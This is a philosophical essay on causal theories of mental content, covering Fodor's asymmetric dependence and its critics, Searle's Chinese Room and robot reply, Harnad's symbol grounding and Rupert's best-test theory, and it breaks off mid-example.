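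Fodor's wording gives him a partial answer, because the condition covers only things that *actually* cause "dog", and most people have never had electrodes in their brains. But suppose a woman meets the condition on Monday, and on Tuesday a surgeon's electrode makes her think of a dog. She no longer meets the condition, although she thinks about dogs just as she did before. The theory doesn't imply that her symbol has lost its meaning, because the condition is only sufficient, but it no longer explains why the symbol has that meaning. A better repair would be to count only causes that act through her senses or her other symbols. It seems possible to state this restriction without mentioning meaning, so Fodor may only need to amend his theory.

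Ted Warfield defended Fodor by reading one of the conditions differently and adding another. Adams and Aizawa, who had argued that the theory was both too strong and too weak, replied that they had suggested these changes themselves and that neither saved the theory.

### Who decides what the cases are

Fodor also had a more general answer to critics who said that real symbols don't meet his conditions. He wrote in 1990 that he was doing philosophy, so "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals." He argued that if "dog" would mean dog in an imaginary person who met the conditions, he had shown how one physical thing could be about another, even if no real person meets them.

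Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, rejects this defence. If a real person's symbol for dogs turned out to meet Fodor's conditions for meaning something else, the theory would be false, so real cases do matter. Stipulation also makes mistakes too easy to explain. A theorist could pick any property Z, propose that links with Z determine content, and describe an imaginary person whose correct links have Z and whose mistaken links lack it. Moreover, Fodor made his own theory plausible by appealing to what people actually do, suggesting that their other uses of a word rest on their applying it to things, so what people actually do can also count against the theory.

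The electrode case shows only that real symbols fail Fodor's conditions. A problem about the senses is worse for him, because there a symbol meets the conditions and the theory gives it the wrong meaning.

### The image on the retina

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this problem with an unrealistically simple case, in which dogs always produce the same pattern on a creature's retina and that pattern causes the creature's symbol "dog". If the pattern stopped causing "dog", dogs would stop causing "dog" too. But if dogs changed their appearance, they would no longer cause "dog", while the pattern still would whenever something else produced it, such as an old photograph. So the link between dogs and "dog" depends on the link between the pattern and "dog", and not the other way round. On Fodor's theory, the symbol therefore means the pattern rather than dogs.

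Fodor could perhaps accept this about such a creature, which can detect dogs in only one way. But people see dogs from the front and from the side, and hear and smell them too. If dogs no longer produced any of the usual patterns, each pattern would still cause "dog", so the patterns' links don't depend on the dogs' link. If one pattern stopped causing "dog", dogs would still cause it through the others, so the dogs' link doesn't depend on that pattern's link either. Since there is no link on which all the others depend, the conditions no longer give "dog" the wrong meaning, but they don't give it any other meaning. People learn about nearly everything through their senses, so the same would be true of most of their symbols.

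Fodor's 1990 answer relied on the number of sensory patterns that can make a person think of dogs. Which patterns do so depends on what else she believes, so the sight of a chewed slipper might, and nobody could list them all. If "dog" meant the patterns, it would have to mean an endless disjunction of them, and Fodor denied that a simple symbol could mean that. Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge this reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Even if Fodor is right, he has explained only why "dog" doesn't mean the patterns. For it to mean dog, each pattern's link to "dog" would have to depend on the link between dogs and "dog". He could say that it does, because a woman who hears barking thinks of dogs only if she takes barking to be a sign of dogs. But that is already a thought about both barking and dogs.

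### Jadeite and nephrite

Jade is either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which for a long time nobody could tell apart. Suppose a jeweller of that time had a symbol "jade" that both minerals caused. For Fodor, the symbol means jadeite only if its link with nephrite depends on its link with jadeite, and not the other way round. Adams and Aizawa argue that this condition fails, because the jeweller couldn't tell the minerals apart, so anything that stopped one from causing the symbol would also have stopped the other. For the same reason, the symbol can't have meant nephrite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can't have meant jade either, because its link with jade would also have failed if its link with either mineral had failed. The conditions therefore give the symbol no meaning, although the jeweller could obviously think about jade.

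Fodor had accepted that if nobody could possibly tell H2O from XYZ, "water" would be true of both. The jade case suggests that his conditions don't give even this result if there is a separate law for each substance. He could reply that there is only one law, about jade. In his view, small horses cause "horse" because they are horses, and there is no further law about small ones. Jadeite might likewise cause "jade" because it is jade.

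This seems a good answer about jade, but it makes Twin Earth harder for Fodor. Perhaps H2O causes Oscar's "water" only because it is a clear, drinkable liquid, in which case "water" would also be true of XYZ. Fodor has to explain why there is a separate law for H2O but not for jadeite.

### Does meaning explain the dependence?

Several critics, including Seager, Wallis, Gibson, and Adams and Aizawa, suspected that Fodor's explanation was circular. A token of "dog" is a chemical event in some neurons. We would expect many things to be able to cause such an event independently of one another, so it is unclear why foxes should be able to cause it only because dogs can. The natural answer is that "dog" means dog, and people who see foxes sometimes take them for dogs. But this answer relies on the meaning of "dog", which Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

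In 1990 Fodor agreed that speakers' intentions keep the dependences in place for words. He suggested that content might still consist in the dependences, whatever keeps them in place. Similarly, the intentions of a bank's managers may keep it solvent, but solvency consists in owning more than it owes, and we can define it without mentioning the managers.

This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it works better for words than for mental symbols. A speaker's intentions about the English word "dog" get their content from her thoughts. She has no intentions about the symbols in her brain, and if she did, those intentions would need content too. Something else must make some of a mental symbol's causal links depend on others.

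Greenberg thinks Fodor's account seems plausible because two claims are easy to confuse. Everyone agrees that thoughts of Van Gogh make a person think of stars only because her symbol "star" means star. Fodor needs the much more controversial claim that these thoughts do so only because stars cause "star".

When one thing is mistaken for another that it looks like, Fodor can avoid mentioning meaning, because foxes cause "dog" through the same doglike look that dogs do. Greenberg argues that this shared route doesn't give Fodor the dependence he needs either.

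### Stars and slow comets

Each of Fodor's laws is about one person's symbol, so learning, ageing or an injury can create or end a law. Greenberg finds this odd but grants Fodor the laws, and asks whether they depend on one another as the theory requires. In his example, a person regularly mistakes slow comets for stars, so both cause her symbol "star".

Laws of this kind hold because of some mechanism. Part of the mechanism is in the thinker and includes her eyes, her beliefs about what stars look like and whatever makes her use "star" as she does. The rest is outside her, since the stars have to shine. Fodor assumes that the only way to break the law about stars is to change how she uses "star", which would break the law about comets too. But thick clouds of dust around the stars would also break it, without changing anything in her. Comets would then still cause "star" although stars no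 longer did. If the dust were around the comets instead, stars would still cause "star" and comets would not. So neither law depends on the other.

Greenberg states the requirement more generally in terms of mechanisms. The comet law would depend asymmetrically on the star law only if the comet law's mechanism contained all of the star law's mechanism and something more. The comet law's mechanism contains the thinker's eyes and beliefs, but not the light from the stars.

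Two replies suggest themselves:

- *She would soon learn to recognise the dusty stars.* That would take time, and Fodor had insisted, because of Pavlov's dogs, that the dependence must hold at a single time.
- *The dust only interferes with the law about stars and doesn't end it.* Greenberg answers that if every change of this kind were only interference, nothing could ever end a law, and a law would hold even if no part of its mechanism existed.

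Associations make the problem worse. A person's thoughts of Van Gogh may cause "star" because he painted a night sky, and her thoughts of nuclear fusion may cause it because she believes fusion takes place inside stars. If her eyesight deteriorated so much that points of light no longer caused "star", these thoughts would still cause it.

Fodor restated his theory in 1991, in reply to Boghossian, who had argued that it depended on ideal conditions after all. He proposed comparing how much we would have to change to break each law without breaking the other. To get a world in which H2O causes Oscar's "water" and XYZ doesn't, we need only make the two liquids distinguishable. To get a world in which XYZ causes it and H2O doesn't, we must also change what Oscar intends "water" to apply to.

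The new version doesn't help with the comets, because putting dust around stars is the same sort of change as putting it around comets. Fodor could count only changes in the thinker, but he would have to justify doing so, and the most basic law would then seem to connect "star" with anything that looks like a star. The image on the retina raises much the same difficulty. This objection to asymmetric dependence seems to be the hardest to answer.

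### Putnam on soldiers and pressure cookers

In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam objects to the counterfactuals themselves. If somebody asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause "cat", he would want to know what situation they had in mind. If they told him to suppose that the word referred to something else, he could answer, but only by using the notion of reference, which Fodor is trying to explain.

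Soldiers cause tokens of "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor's theory requires that real soldiers would still cause these tokens if pretenders stopped causing them. Putnam thinks that as long as the word means soldier, some pretenders will fool people. He concludes that if pretenders stopped causing the word, it would most likely be because its meaning had changed, and then soldiers would stop causing it too. Fodor could reply by imagining people who always recognize pretenders. Putnam answers that such people would be very unlike us, and that we can't describe what they know without assuming that they can already refer to things.

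This argument is more convincing for an English word, which millions of people use, than for one person's mental symbol. A sentry who began to check everyone's papers might never be fooled again, and what he meant by "soldier" would not have to change.

Putnam also invents the word "superbillionaire" for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. Suppose there are six such people, who keep their wealth secret and never use the word. Then perhaps no superbillionaire has ever caused a token of the word, yet it refers to all six. Fodor could reply that his theory covers only simple symbols, and that this one is made up of simpler ones. Putnam answers that we can't tell which words have definitions until we have interpreted the language. But a mental symbol could be complex whether or not anyone knew it, so Fodor's reply seems good enough.

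Words for things that don't exist are more difficult. Uslu describes Lynne Rudder Baker's example of a "shunicorn", a small zebra with a horn that looks just like a unicorn. Shunicorns ought to cause "unicorn" only by mistake. But since neither animal exists, we have no reason to think that a world in which only unicorns cause the symbol is nearer to ours than one in which only shunicorns do. Either the two laws are independent or each depends on the other, and the theory can't accept either result. Fodor could exclude "unicorn" from the theory, but he had hoped to cover it.

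Putnam's most general objection is to the notion of a cause. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we say that the stuck valve caused the explosion. The cooker also would not have exploded with a hole in its side, but nobody would say that the absence of a hole was the cause. What we call the cause depends on what interests us, and we can't be interested in something unless we can think about it.

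If Fodor counts every contributing factor as a cause, the past habits of English speakers are among the causes of "cat", and the dependence runs the wrong way. Without those habits the word wouldn't exist, so cats couldn't cause it. But if cats stopped causing "cat" because the word had come to mean something else, the habits would still contribute to its use.

Fodor thought he was entitled to use the ordinary notion of cause because geologists use it. Putnam concludes that human interests play a part even in geology. His argument is as much a problem for Stampe and Dretske as for Fodor, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the valve would have caused the explosion whatever people were interested in.

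### *The Elm and the Expert*

In his 1991 replies to critics, Fodor accepted that there are laws about shirts and about crumpled things, although in 1980 he had denied that there were any laws about pencils.

He made larger changes in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He dropped the requirement that dogs have actually caused some tokens of "dog", and he gave up narrow content, keeping only wide content. He still held that thinking is computation over symbols identified by their form.

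Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain why a computational account of mental processes and a causal theory of content seem impossible to combine. Psychologists explain behaviour by the content of mental states, but the processes that produce behaviour respond only to the form of mental symbols. If content is a relation to things outside the head, nothing about a symbol's form can guarantee its content. Fodor compared expecting such a guarantee to expecting a person's ears to guarantee that he has siblings.

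Fodor answered that psychology doesn't need a guarantee that form and content go together. The laws of psychology have exceptions anyway, so it is enough if the two go together reliably in worlds with the same laws of nature as ours. Similarly, a piece of paper can look like a dollar bill without being one, but in practice nearly all paper that looks like a dollar bill is one, because the police stop most counterfeiters.

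Fodor then considered cases in which symbols have the same content but different forms, or the reverse. Oedipus has two symbols with the same content, since "Jocasta" and "my Mum" refer to the same woman. Fodor regarded this as a rare accident, because people usually know the facts that their success depends on. If they often failed to realise that two names referred to the same person, their plans would keep going wrong. In the Twin Earth case, symbols of the same form have different contents, but Fodor thought psychologists could ignore this because there is no such planet near us. Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor promised mechanisms like the police but instead gave reasons for not needing any, though they regard this as a minor failing.

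They are more worried about an example of Quine's. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, so any law connecting rabbits with a symbol comes with one connecting their parts with it. But "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" mean different things. Fodor suggested telling such meanings apart by finding out which sentences a person will accept. If her symbols mean *rabbit* and *front half of a rabbit*, she will never accept that one thing is both. If they mean *rabbit part* and *part of the front half of a rabbit*, she will sometimes accept this, since a nose is both.

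This makes inference part of what determines content, a view Fodor had opposed for years. Brook and Stainton add that the test shows only how she combines symbols, and that nothing in Fodor's account ensures that this matches what the symbols mean. They propose instead that a symbol's content depends partly on *how* things cause it. A whole rabbit and its ear have different causal powers, which could distinguish the two contents without appealing to inference.

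They also argue that dropping the requirement about actual causes has consequences Fodor overlooked. Oedipus's two symbols have the same content if the same woman has caused both. If only what *would* cause them matters, it is hard to find one disposition that both symbols share. Oscar and his twin present the opposite problem, because each would say "water" in front of either liquid, so there is no difference between them. Fodor's 1990 answer relied on each man's intentions about his own samples, which seems to make content depend on which samples he has met, and so on the past.

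### Reference without other meaning

Fodor returned to the rivals of his theory in *Concepts* (1998). Stainton and Viger (2000) remark in their review that he had been making many of the same complaints since 1970. He objected to definitions and webs of belief, and argued that experiments on how people process words count against the idea that a word calls up a complex mental definition. He also argued that prototypes, or typical examples, don't combine as meanings do. In his example, a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

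Fodor concluded that most concepts are simple and get their content from their connection with the world. He then had to say what doorknobs have in common, apart from being doorknobs, that a law could connect with the symbol "doorknob". He answered that being a doorknob is a matter of how things strike minds like ours. Greenberg notes that such laws then turn out to be about our minds and not really about doorknobs. Fodor's answer is plausible for things people make for their own purposes, but it means the outside world contributes less to the content of "doorknob" than a causal theorist might have hoped.

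Fodor wrote *Minds without Meanings* (2015) with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, two years before his death. They argue that reference is the only kind of meaning concepts have. Since Frege, many philosophers had held that names such as "Cicero" and "Tully" differ in a second kind of meaning, called sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that someone who doesn't know that Cicero is Tully has two symbols of different forms for the same man. Mental processes respond to form, so the difference in form is enough to explain why she can believe that Cicero orates and doubt that Tully does, without a difference in meaning.

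Fodor and Pylyshyn still had to explain reference, and they began with things a person can see. In Pylyshyn's experiments, people watched identical shapes move about on a screen and could keep track of four or five at once. The tracked shapes looked just like the others, so Pylyshyn concluded that the visual system can pick out an object without first describing it. If so, a causal link could connect a thinker with a particular thing before she had any concept that applied to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had much less to say about how thoughts refer to things that nobody can see.

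Fodor and Pylyshyn's view also makes Baker's and Putnam's examples harder to explain. "Unicorn" and "witch" both refer to nothing, so if reference is the only kind of content, the two symbols don't seem to differ in content. Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that they differ in form, but two symbols for the same man also differ in form, and on this view those have the same content.

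## 1985 to 2002: what the causal theories say about Searle's robot

When Fodor defended the robot reply in 1980, he could not say which causal link between a symbol and the world was the right one. By 1990 he, Dretske and Millikan had each proposed an answer with consequences for a robot like Searle's.

Suppose that the robot works in a restaurant kitchen. When its camera points at a hamburger, its program produces the symbol "hamburger" and its arm puts the food on a plate. A plastic hamburger from the window display sometimes causes the same symbol, and the robot serves the plastic one. Before the engineers built the robot, its computer stood in a sealed room, taking in typed characters and printing others. After a year in the kitchen, the robot has changed some of its own responses because customers complained about the plastic hamburgers.

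### The kitchen robot

In 1985, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add; people do, using the machines. Similarly, the new robot's symbol may be a good indicator of hamburgers, but it has the job of indicating them only because engineers wanted it to, so its content is as borrowed as that of Dennett's drinks machine. The encyclopedia compares such states to counterfeit money, which can be identical to real money but have the wrong history.

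But Dretske objects to the robot's history rather than its materials. A year of successes and failures in the kitchen could give "hamburger" a function that no engineer assigned to it, and then the robot could have thoughts about hamburgers.

Millikan's theory gives the same answers for a different reason. The consumer of the symbol is whatever controls the arm. On the robot's first day, no controller of this kind has ever survived because it put hamburgers on plates, so the symbol has no function it could fail to perform, apart from the one the engineers intended.

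The two theories give different answers if the manufacturer copies the year-old robot's memory into a thousand new machines. Dretske's 1988 account depends on what the individual has learned, and the new machines have learned nothing, so their symbols seem to have no content of their own. Millikan can say that functions pass to copies, as they do with hearts, so the new machines' symbols would mean hamburger from the start. Her answer seems more natural, because it is hard to believe that robots with the same memory think different things. But the same intuition makes it hard to believe that Swampman thinks nothing.

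On Fodor's theory, it is enough that hamburgers cause the robot's symbol "hamburger" and that plastic ones cause it only because real ones do. Learning and copying don't matter. If the camera became able to tell the two apart, real hamburgers would still cause the symbol but plastic ones would not. As with Swampman, the symbol has its content either at once or after its first few causes, depending on the version of the theory. If the robot has only one way of recognising hamburgers, the problem of the retina returns, since the symbol might mean a pattern in the camera. The sealed computer lacks this causal connection to hamburgers, unless the person at the keyboard provides it by seeing them and typing.

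For an inner-role theorist like Rapaport, "hamburger" can already have its content in the sealed room, without the robot, and the camera only gives the computer more symbols to work with.

| Does "hamburger" mean hamburger? | Sealed computer | Robot on its first day | Robot after a year of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal account | Yes, with the right program | Yes, with the right program | Yes, with the right program |
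| Rapaport | Yes, in a large enough network | Yes, in a large enough network | Yes, in a large enough network |
| Dretske | No | No | Yes |
| Millikan | No | No, unless it inherits a function from earlier robots | Yes |
| Fodor | No | Yes, at once or after the first few causes | Yes |
| Searle | No | No | No |

None of the three causal theories mentions the man in the robot's head. If he always follows his rules, he is part of the route by which hamburgers cause the symbol, as a wire would be. If he sometimes handed out the symbol on a whim, it would have a cause that didn't depend on hamburgers, and the robot would be like the woman with an electrode in her brain. Fodor had said in 1980 that a causal link through the man was the wrong kind, but his own conditions give no reason to think so as long as the man is reliable.

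### Rey and Boden on who understands

Georges Rey's *What's really going on in Searle's “Chinese room”* (1986) combined the systems reply with the robot reply, which Searle had mostly answered separately. Rey noted that a system that only exchanges written messages is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who also sees things and acts on them, so passing for a person in conversation isn't enough for understanding. For Rey, the right candidate is a whole system with senses and limbs, in which the man is only the central processor. Its symbols would get their content from what they indicate, roughly as Stampe and Fodor had proposed. Hauser's *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997) quotes with approval Rey's remark that Searle's argument "has commanded more respect than it deserves."

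The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a test of whose thoughts these would be. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might answer "My old friend Shakey". If someone phones Searle inside it and asks him the same question in English, he will complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashes half of Tokyo while he follows his rules, nobody could convict him of it. So if anyone is speaking Chinese here, it isn't Searle. But this doesn't show that anyone is speaking Chinese, since the words on a tape also don't belong to the person who presses the button.

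Rey returned to the subject in 2002 with what he called a modest mind, a system that perceives, reasons from evidence, makes decisions from its goals and its picture of the world, and translates between Chinese and an inner code. He argued that we could explain what such a system does only by crediting it with the same states as a Chinese speaker. Searle would reply that the program could explain it. That is true, but a modest mind's program contains far more than the rule book for conversation that makes Searle's room seem to lack understanding.

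The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that Searle had looked for understanding in the wrong place. Psychologists say that people, not their brains, see bean sprouts and understand English, though their brains make this possible. In the robot, Searle plays the part of the brain, so on her view his failure to understand is no more surprising than a brain's.

Dennett had made a similar claim about his own brain, and Searle found it as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett told him to try the verb "enjoy" instead, because nobody expects to find the part of a person that enjoys pizza. These examples don't settle whether understanding is more like digesting or enjoying, but they show that a part's failure to understand is weak evidence that the whole doesn't understand.

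Boden also denied that a program is purely formal. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply*, what she called the English reply is that the man must understand enough English to follow his rules, so there is already some understanding in the room. In a real computer nobody reads the rules, but an instruction makes the machine do something, such as print a character or fetch a number, and this plays the role of the man's English. Boden thought these effects gave a program a "toehold in semantics", because a symbol that makes a machine print is causally connected to printing.

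This answers anyone who thinks of a program as marks on paper. As Dennett (1987) points out in *Fast Thinking*, a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. David Chalmers parodied the confusion by arguing that recipes are syntactic, that syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. But Searle can reply that a cake is crumbly because of the flour, and that a recipe calling for beer cans wouldn't work. Boden's toehold is also small. It might explain how an instruction means *print*, but not how a symbol in the same program means hamburger, because the sealed computer does nothing to hamburgers. To explain the hamburger symbol, she too needed the robot.

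### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published Searle's paper. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he recalls that he thought the argument was trivial and meant to refute it. He joined an internet discussion group to do so, but found the other objections so bad that he spent months defending Searle. Searle eventually wrote to say that they agreed on the essential point. Harnad came to accept that understanding requires more than running a program, and he asked what else it requires.

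Harnad put the problem in terms of a dictionary in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese looks up a string of characters and finds only more characters to look up. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, because scholars have deciphered ancient languages with little else. They could do it because they already had a language and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a *first* language from such a dictionary alone, and that a machine with nothing but symbols is in the same position. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

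Fodor's answer was to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad complained that this made the connection sound like plugging in a camera, when working out how a system picks out horses or hamburgers is very nearly the whole problem of explaining thought. He proposed a design with three layers:

- *Iconic representations* are inner copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
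- *Categorical representations* keep only the features that separate members of a category from things one might confuse with them. They let the system give the same name to every horse and withhold it from donkeys. Some may be innate, but experience must supply most of them, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them from feedback about the right names.
- *Symbolic representations* are strings of these names. If "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together.

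Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight. Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built up in the same way and inherit its grounding from the basic names. The symbols have a formal structure, as Fodor wanted, but the shape of a categorical representation isn't arbitrary, so the system isn't a computer with sense organs attached.

Harnad's proposal goes further than anything in Fodor in explaining how a machine might learn to find horses, but it doesn't resolve the old difficulties about what makes "horse" mean horse. The network learns to separate horses from whatever else was in its training, and Harnad says that its solution is provisional. If a network that has never encountered a plastic hamburger calls one a hamburger, the disjunction problem returns. Harnad's test is whether the system can recognise and describe all the things its symbols refer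 to, but to apply the test we must already know what they refer to. His definition of "zebra" as a horse with stripes also fits a horse that somebody has painted with stripes, and if Fodor was right about words, few can be defined this way.

Harnad's design does escape the Chinese Room, however. In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), he uses the example of a thermostat, where a computer could replace the part that compares the temperature with a setting, but not the thermometer or the furnace. He argues that the same goes for thinking, if sensing is part of it. If mental states are nothing but computation, Searle can find out whether a computer understands Chinese by running its program himself. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it offers a look into another mind that we can't normally have. It fails if sensing is part of understanding, because Searle can manipulate the symbols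 but can't be the camera. If he receives the camera's output instead, he is only part of the system, and the systems reply works after all.

This is a better answer than Fodor's to Searle's man in the robot, but a system can escape the argument without understanding anything, as a thermostat does.

Harnad ends his 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by admitting that a system could pass his tests without "subjective meaning". In a 2003 encyclopedia article of the same title, he calls grounding necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. A robot could live among us for a lifetime and pick out everything it talked about without experiencing anything. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to Searle, Harnad says that only minds have meaningful states, because there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat. He then wonders whether the meaning in a grounded robot is just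 a stronger form of borrowed meaning. Fodor and Dretske would say that he has conceded too much, because on their theories what the robot's symbols are about and whether it feels anything are separate questions.

### Fodor changes his argument

Fodor answered Searle again in 1991, in a short piece called "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room". He no longer relied on the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the man in the room does not run the program at all, because when a machine runs a program, each symbol must be the immediate cause of the next. In the room, one character leads to another only because a man reads it, consults his rules and decides to obey them. So the room isn't the same machine as a Chinese speaker's brain, even if it produces the same answers, and its failure to understand doesn't count against the view that anything that was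 the same machine would understand.

Searle replied that this was "perhaps the most desperate" of the "zillions" of criticisms he had received. He said Fodor was claiming, without giving any argument, that because the man sets out to carry out the steps of the program, he isn't carrying them out.

Fodor's distinction has some merit, since a computer's next state doesn't depend on anyone's wish to be helpful. But his new definition has consequences that are hard to accept. Turing's paper machine was a person following written instructions for chess, and the word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations by following rules. On Fodor's definition, it seems, none of these people ran the procedures they followed. The brain of Haugeland's Chinese speaker, whose neurons work only because a demon stimulates them, wouldn't run its normal program either, although everybody in that exchange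 thought she understood Chinese.

Harnad makes an objection that also applies to Fodor's piece, which he doesn't mention. The computational view was attractive because it held that the program matters and the hardware doesn't. If Fodor says that the computer is the right kind of hardware and Searle the wrong kind, he admits that the details of the hardware matter. Fodor could answer that he was only saying what counts as running a program, not adding a requirement about materials. Even so, he had moved the argument from how symbols are linked to hamburgers to how symbols are linked to each other, and his theory of content could have helped him only with the first.

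### WordStar in the wall

Searle's 1980 argument assumed that a computer has a syntax and denied only that syntax is enough for meaning. In the 1990s he withdrew that assumption. He argued that a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because people treat it as one, and nothing in physics makes it so. A computation therefore exists only relative to somebody who interprets the machine that way. Searle called the point obvious and wrote, "I should have seen it ten years ago". He claimed that anything can be interpreted as computing, and that the molecules in a wall have some pattern of movement that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program. If he is right, computation can't explain the mind, because there is no computation without a mind to interpret it.

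Chalmers, Block and Haugeland all answered that a wall doesn't run WordStar. Suppose someone types "cat" and the program goes through a thousand states. A wall contains so many molecules that we could pick out a thousand successive arrangements of them and pair each with a state of the program. But if the user had typed "dog", the program would have gone through different states, and there is no reason to think the wall would have gone through matching arrangements. To run a program, a thing must be built so that it would also have taken the right steps with other inputs. Haugeland added that symbols have to be items that a system can reliably write and read back, and that patterns in a wall are not. Rey replied to the claim about physics that a property, such as being a volcano, can be missing from physics without depending on an observer.

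This seems a good answer. Like Fodor's theory of content, it relies on facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, and it makes running a program as objective as being a working clock. But it settles only which steps the machine goes through, not what its symbols mean, since the same steps could be used to count dogs, coins or votes.

The wall argument threatened causal theories less than it threatened the formal account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s if we call light bread 0 and dark bread 1, but nobody has a philosophical problem about how syntax produces breakfast. A causal theorist needs to explain meaning by causes, which exist whatever we call them. Dretske's indicators need not be symbols in any program. Only Fodor, who also held that thinking is computation, needed the wall argument to fail.

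Searle's treatment of biological function threatened Dretske and Millikan more directly. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that a heart has causes and effects but no function, except that we value some of its effects. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, infers that an aeroplane's wings would then really be for flying but an eagle's would not, and that a biologist who said the eagle's wings were for displaying feathers would be no more wrong than anyone else. If Searle is right, teleosemantics has no natural functions with which to explain content. But a teleosemanticist doesn't need to value anything to say that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped. Searle could reply that this history sets no standard that a heart could fail to meet. He would then have to say why the history isn't enough, since biologists seem to mean nothing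 beyond it when they call a heart defective.

### Does a thought have to be possibly conscious?

Both arguments rest on Searle's view of original intentionality. In the 1992 book he defended the *Connection Principle*, that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. A person who isn't thinking about her childhood home still has a memory that is about it, because she could call the memory to mind. On this view, a state that nobody could ever become aware of isn't about anything, though we may describe it *as if* it were, as when we say that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold.

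Searle's reason is that thinking of something always means thinking of it in some particular way, which he calls its *aspectual shape*. Oedipus can think of the same woman as Jocasta or as his mother, and Searle holds that only consciousness can determine which way he is thinking of her. This is a serious challenge to causal theories, because the same woman causes both thoughts. Dennett answers that an aspect is just a description under which someone thinks of a thing, and that Searle gives no good reason why a description couldn't be unconscious. Fodor can answer that Oedipus has two symbols for her. A robot could have two just as easily, though Searle would deny that she appeared to the robot in any way.

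The principle would also rule out a good deal of psychology. Noam Chomsky attributes rules of grammar to speakers, and David Marr described early stages of vision in which the brain sketches an object's outline. People can't become aware of these rules or stages, so on Searle's view they aren't about anything. Dennett asks us to suppose that researchers find one state of a spider's nervous system that tracks where the fly is in the web and another that tracks the best route to it. According to Searle, whether these states represent the fly and the route depends on whether the spider is conscious, and he admits that he has no idea whether crabs or fleas are. Yet the researchers could explain exactly how the spider catches the fly without knowing whether the spider is conscious. Dretske could say that the states are about the fly because indicating it is their function. His account also separates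 having a belief from being aware of it.

Dennett thinks consciousness was Searle's real subject from the start. In "Fast Thinking" he charges Searle with confusing the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness of* meaning can't. The Chinese Room is persuasive because we imagine being the man and finding no understanding of Chinese in his experience. If there can be understanding without that experience, the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese proves little. Harnad, who accepts Searle's argument, agrees with Dennett that it depends on consciousness, and thinks the word "intentional" only obscured this.

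Searle's belief that the same behaviour can occur with or without consciousness was already clear in the 1982 exchange. Dennett had argued that a program connected to the world has real powers, since a computer that runs an oil refinery doesn't just simulate running it. If a program could control everything a human body does, he saw nothing left for the brain's special causal powers to do. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed and work quite differently inside. But we can open up the locomotives and find the difference, and Dennett complained that Searle never said what we would find in a robot without a mind, apart from different materials.

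Searle imagines surgeons gradually replacing a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. In one version, her behaviour stays normal while her experience shrinks to nothing, and she hears her own voice say "I see a red object in front of me" when she sees nothing. Searle concludes that in this case the chips have reproduced the brain's effects on behaviour but not its power to produce consciousness. Dennett points out that this doesn't follow, because the chips may support a new consciousness, which uses her name and has her memories, while the old one fades, and neither the doctors nor the dying patient could tell that this had happened.

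Dennett himself holds that the right program, running fast enough to guide a body through the world, gives a system derived intentionality, and that there is no other kind. This view rejects both Searle's demand for consciousness and the original intentionality that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor were trying to explain. They need a robot's symbol to be about hamburgers whether or not anyone interprets it and whether or not the robot is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that favours them. If a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because that is where it is, the sentence is about that robot, and a listener who takes it to be about a different one is wrong. Searle could say that the sentence gets its meaning from the people who gave the robot its English. To answer him, a causal theorist has to show that a symbol the robot acquired for itself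 is also about something, however anyone interprets it.

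## From 1997: newer causal theories and the limits of the approach

Fodor's theory depended on what would happen if a thinker's connections with dogs changed, which is hard to check. In *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, Robert Rupert (1999) proposed a causal theory that relies on what has already happened to the thinker. He argued that a symbol for a natural kind stands for the kind that causes it most efficiently. For Rupert, natural kinds are those that are useful in sciences such as chemistry and biology, like gold, bacteria and tigers.

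### The most efficient cause

Rupert measures how efficiently horses cause "horse" in him by taking every occasion on which a horse has made him token any symbol, and calculating the fraction on which he tokened "horse". He calls this fraction a *success rate*. Perhaps horses cause only 5% of his "horse" tokens, since he also tokens "horse" when people mention horses or when one thought leads to another. But when he reacts to a horse, he tokens "horse" almost every time, so the success rate of horses is probably above 99%. A cow on a dark night occasionally makes him token "horse" too, but cows usually make him token something else.

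The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an imaginary thinker who has met thirteen things of three kinds. One of her symbols has this record:

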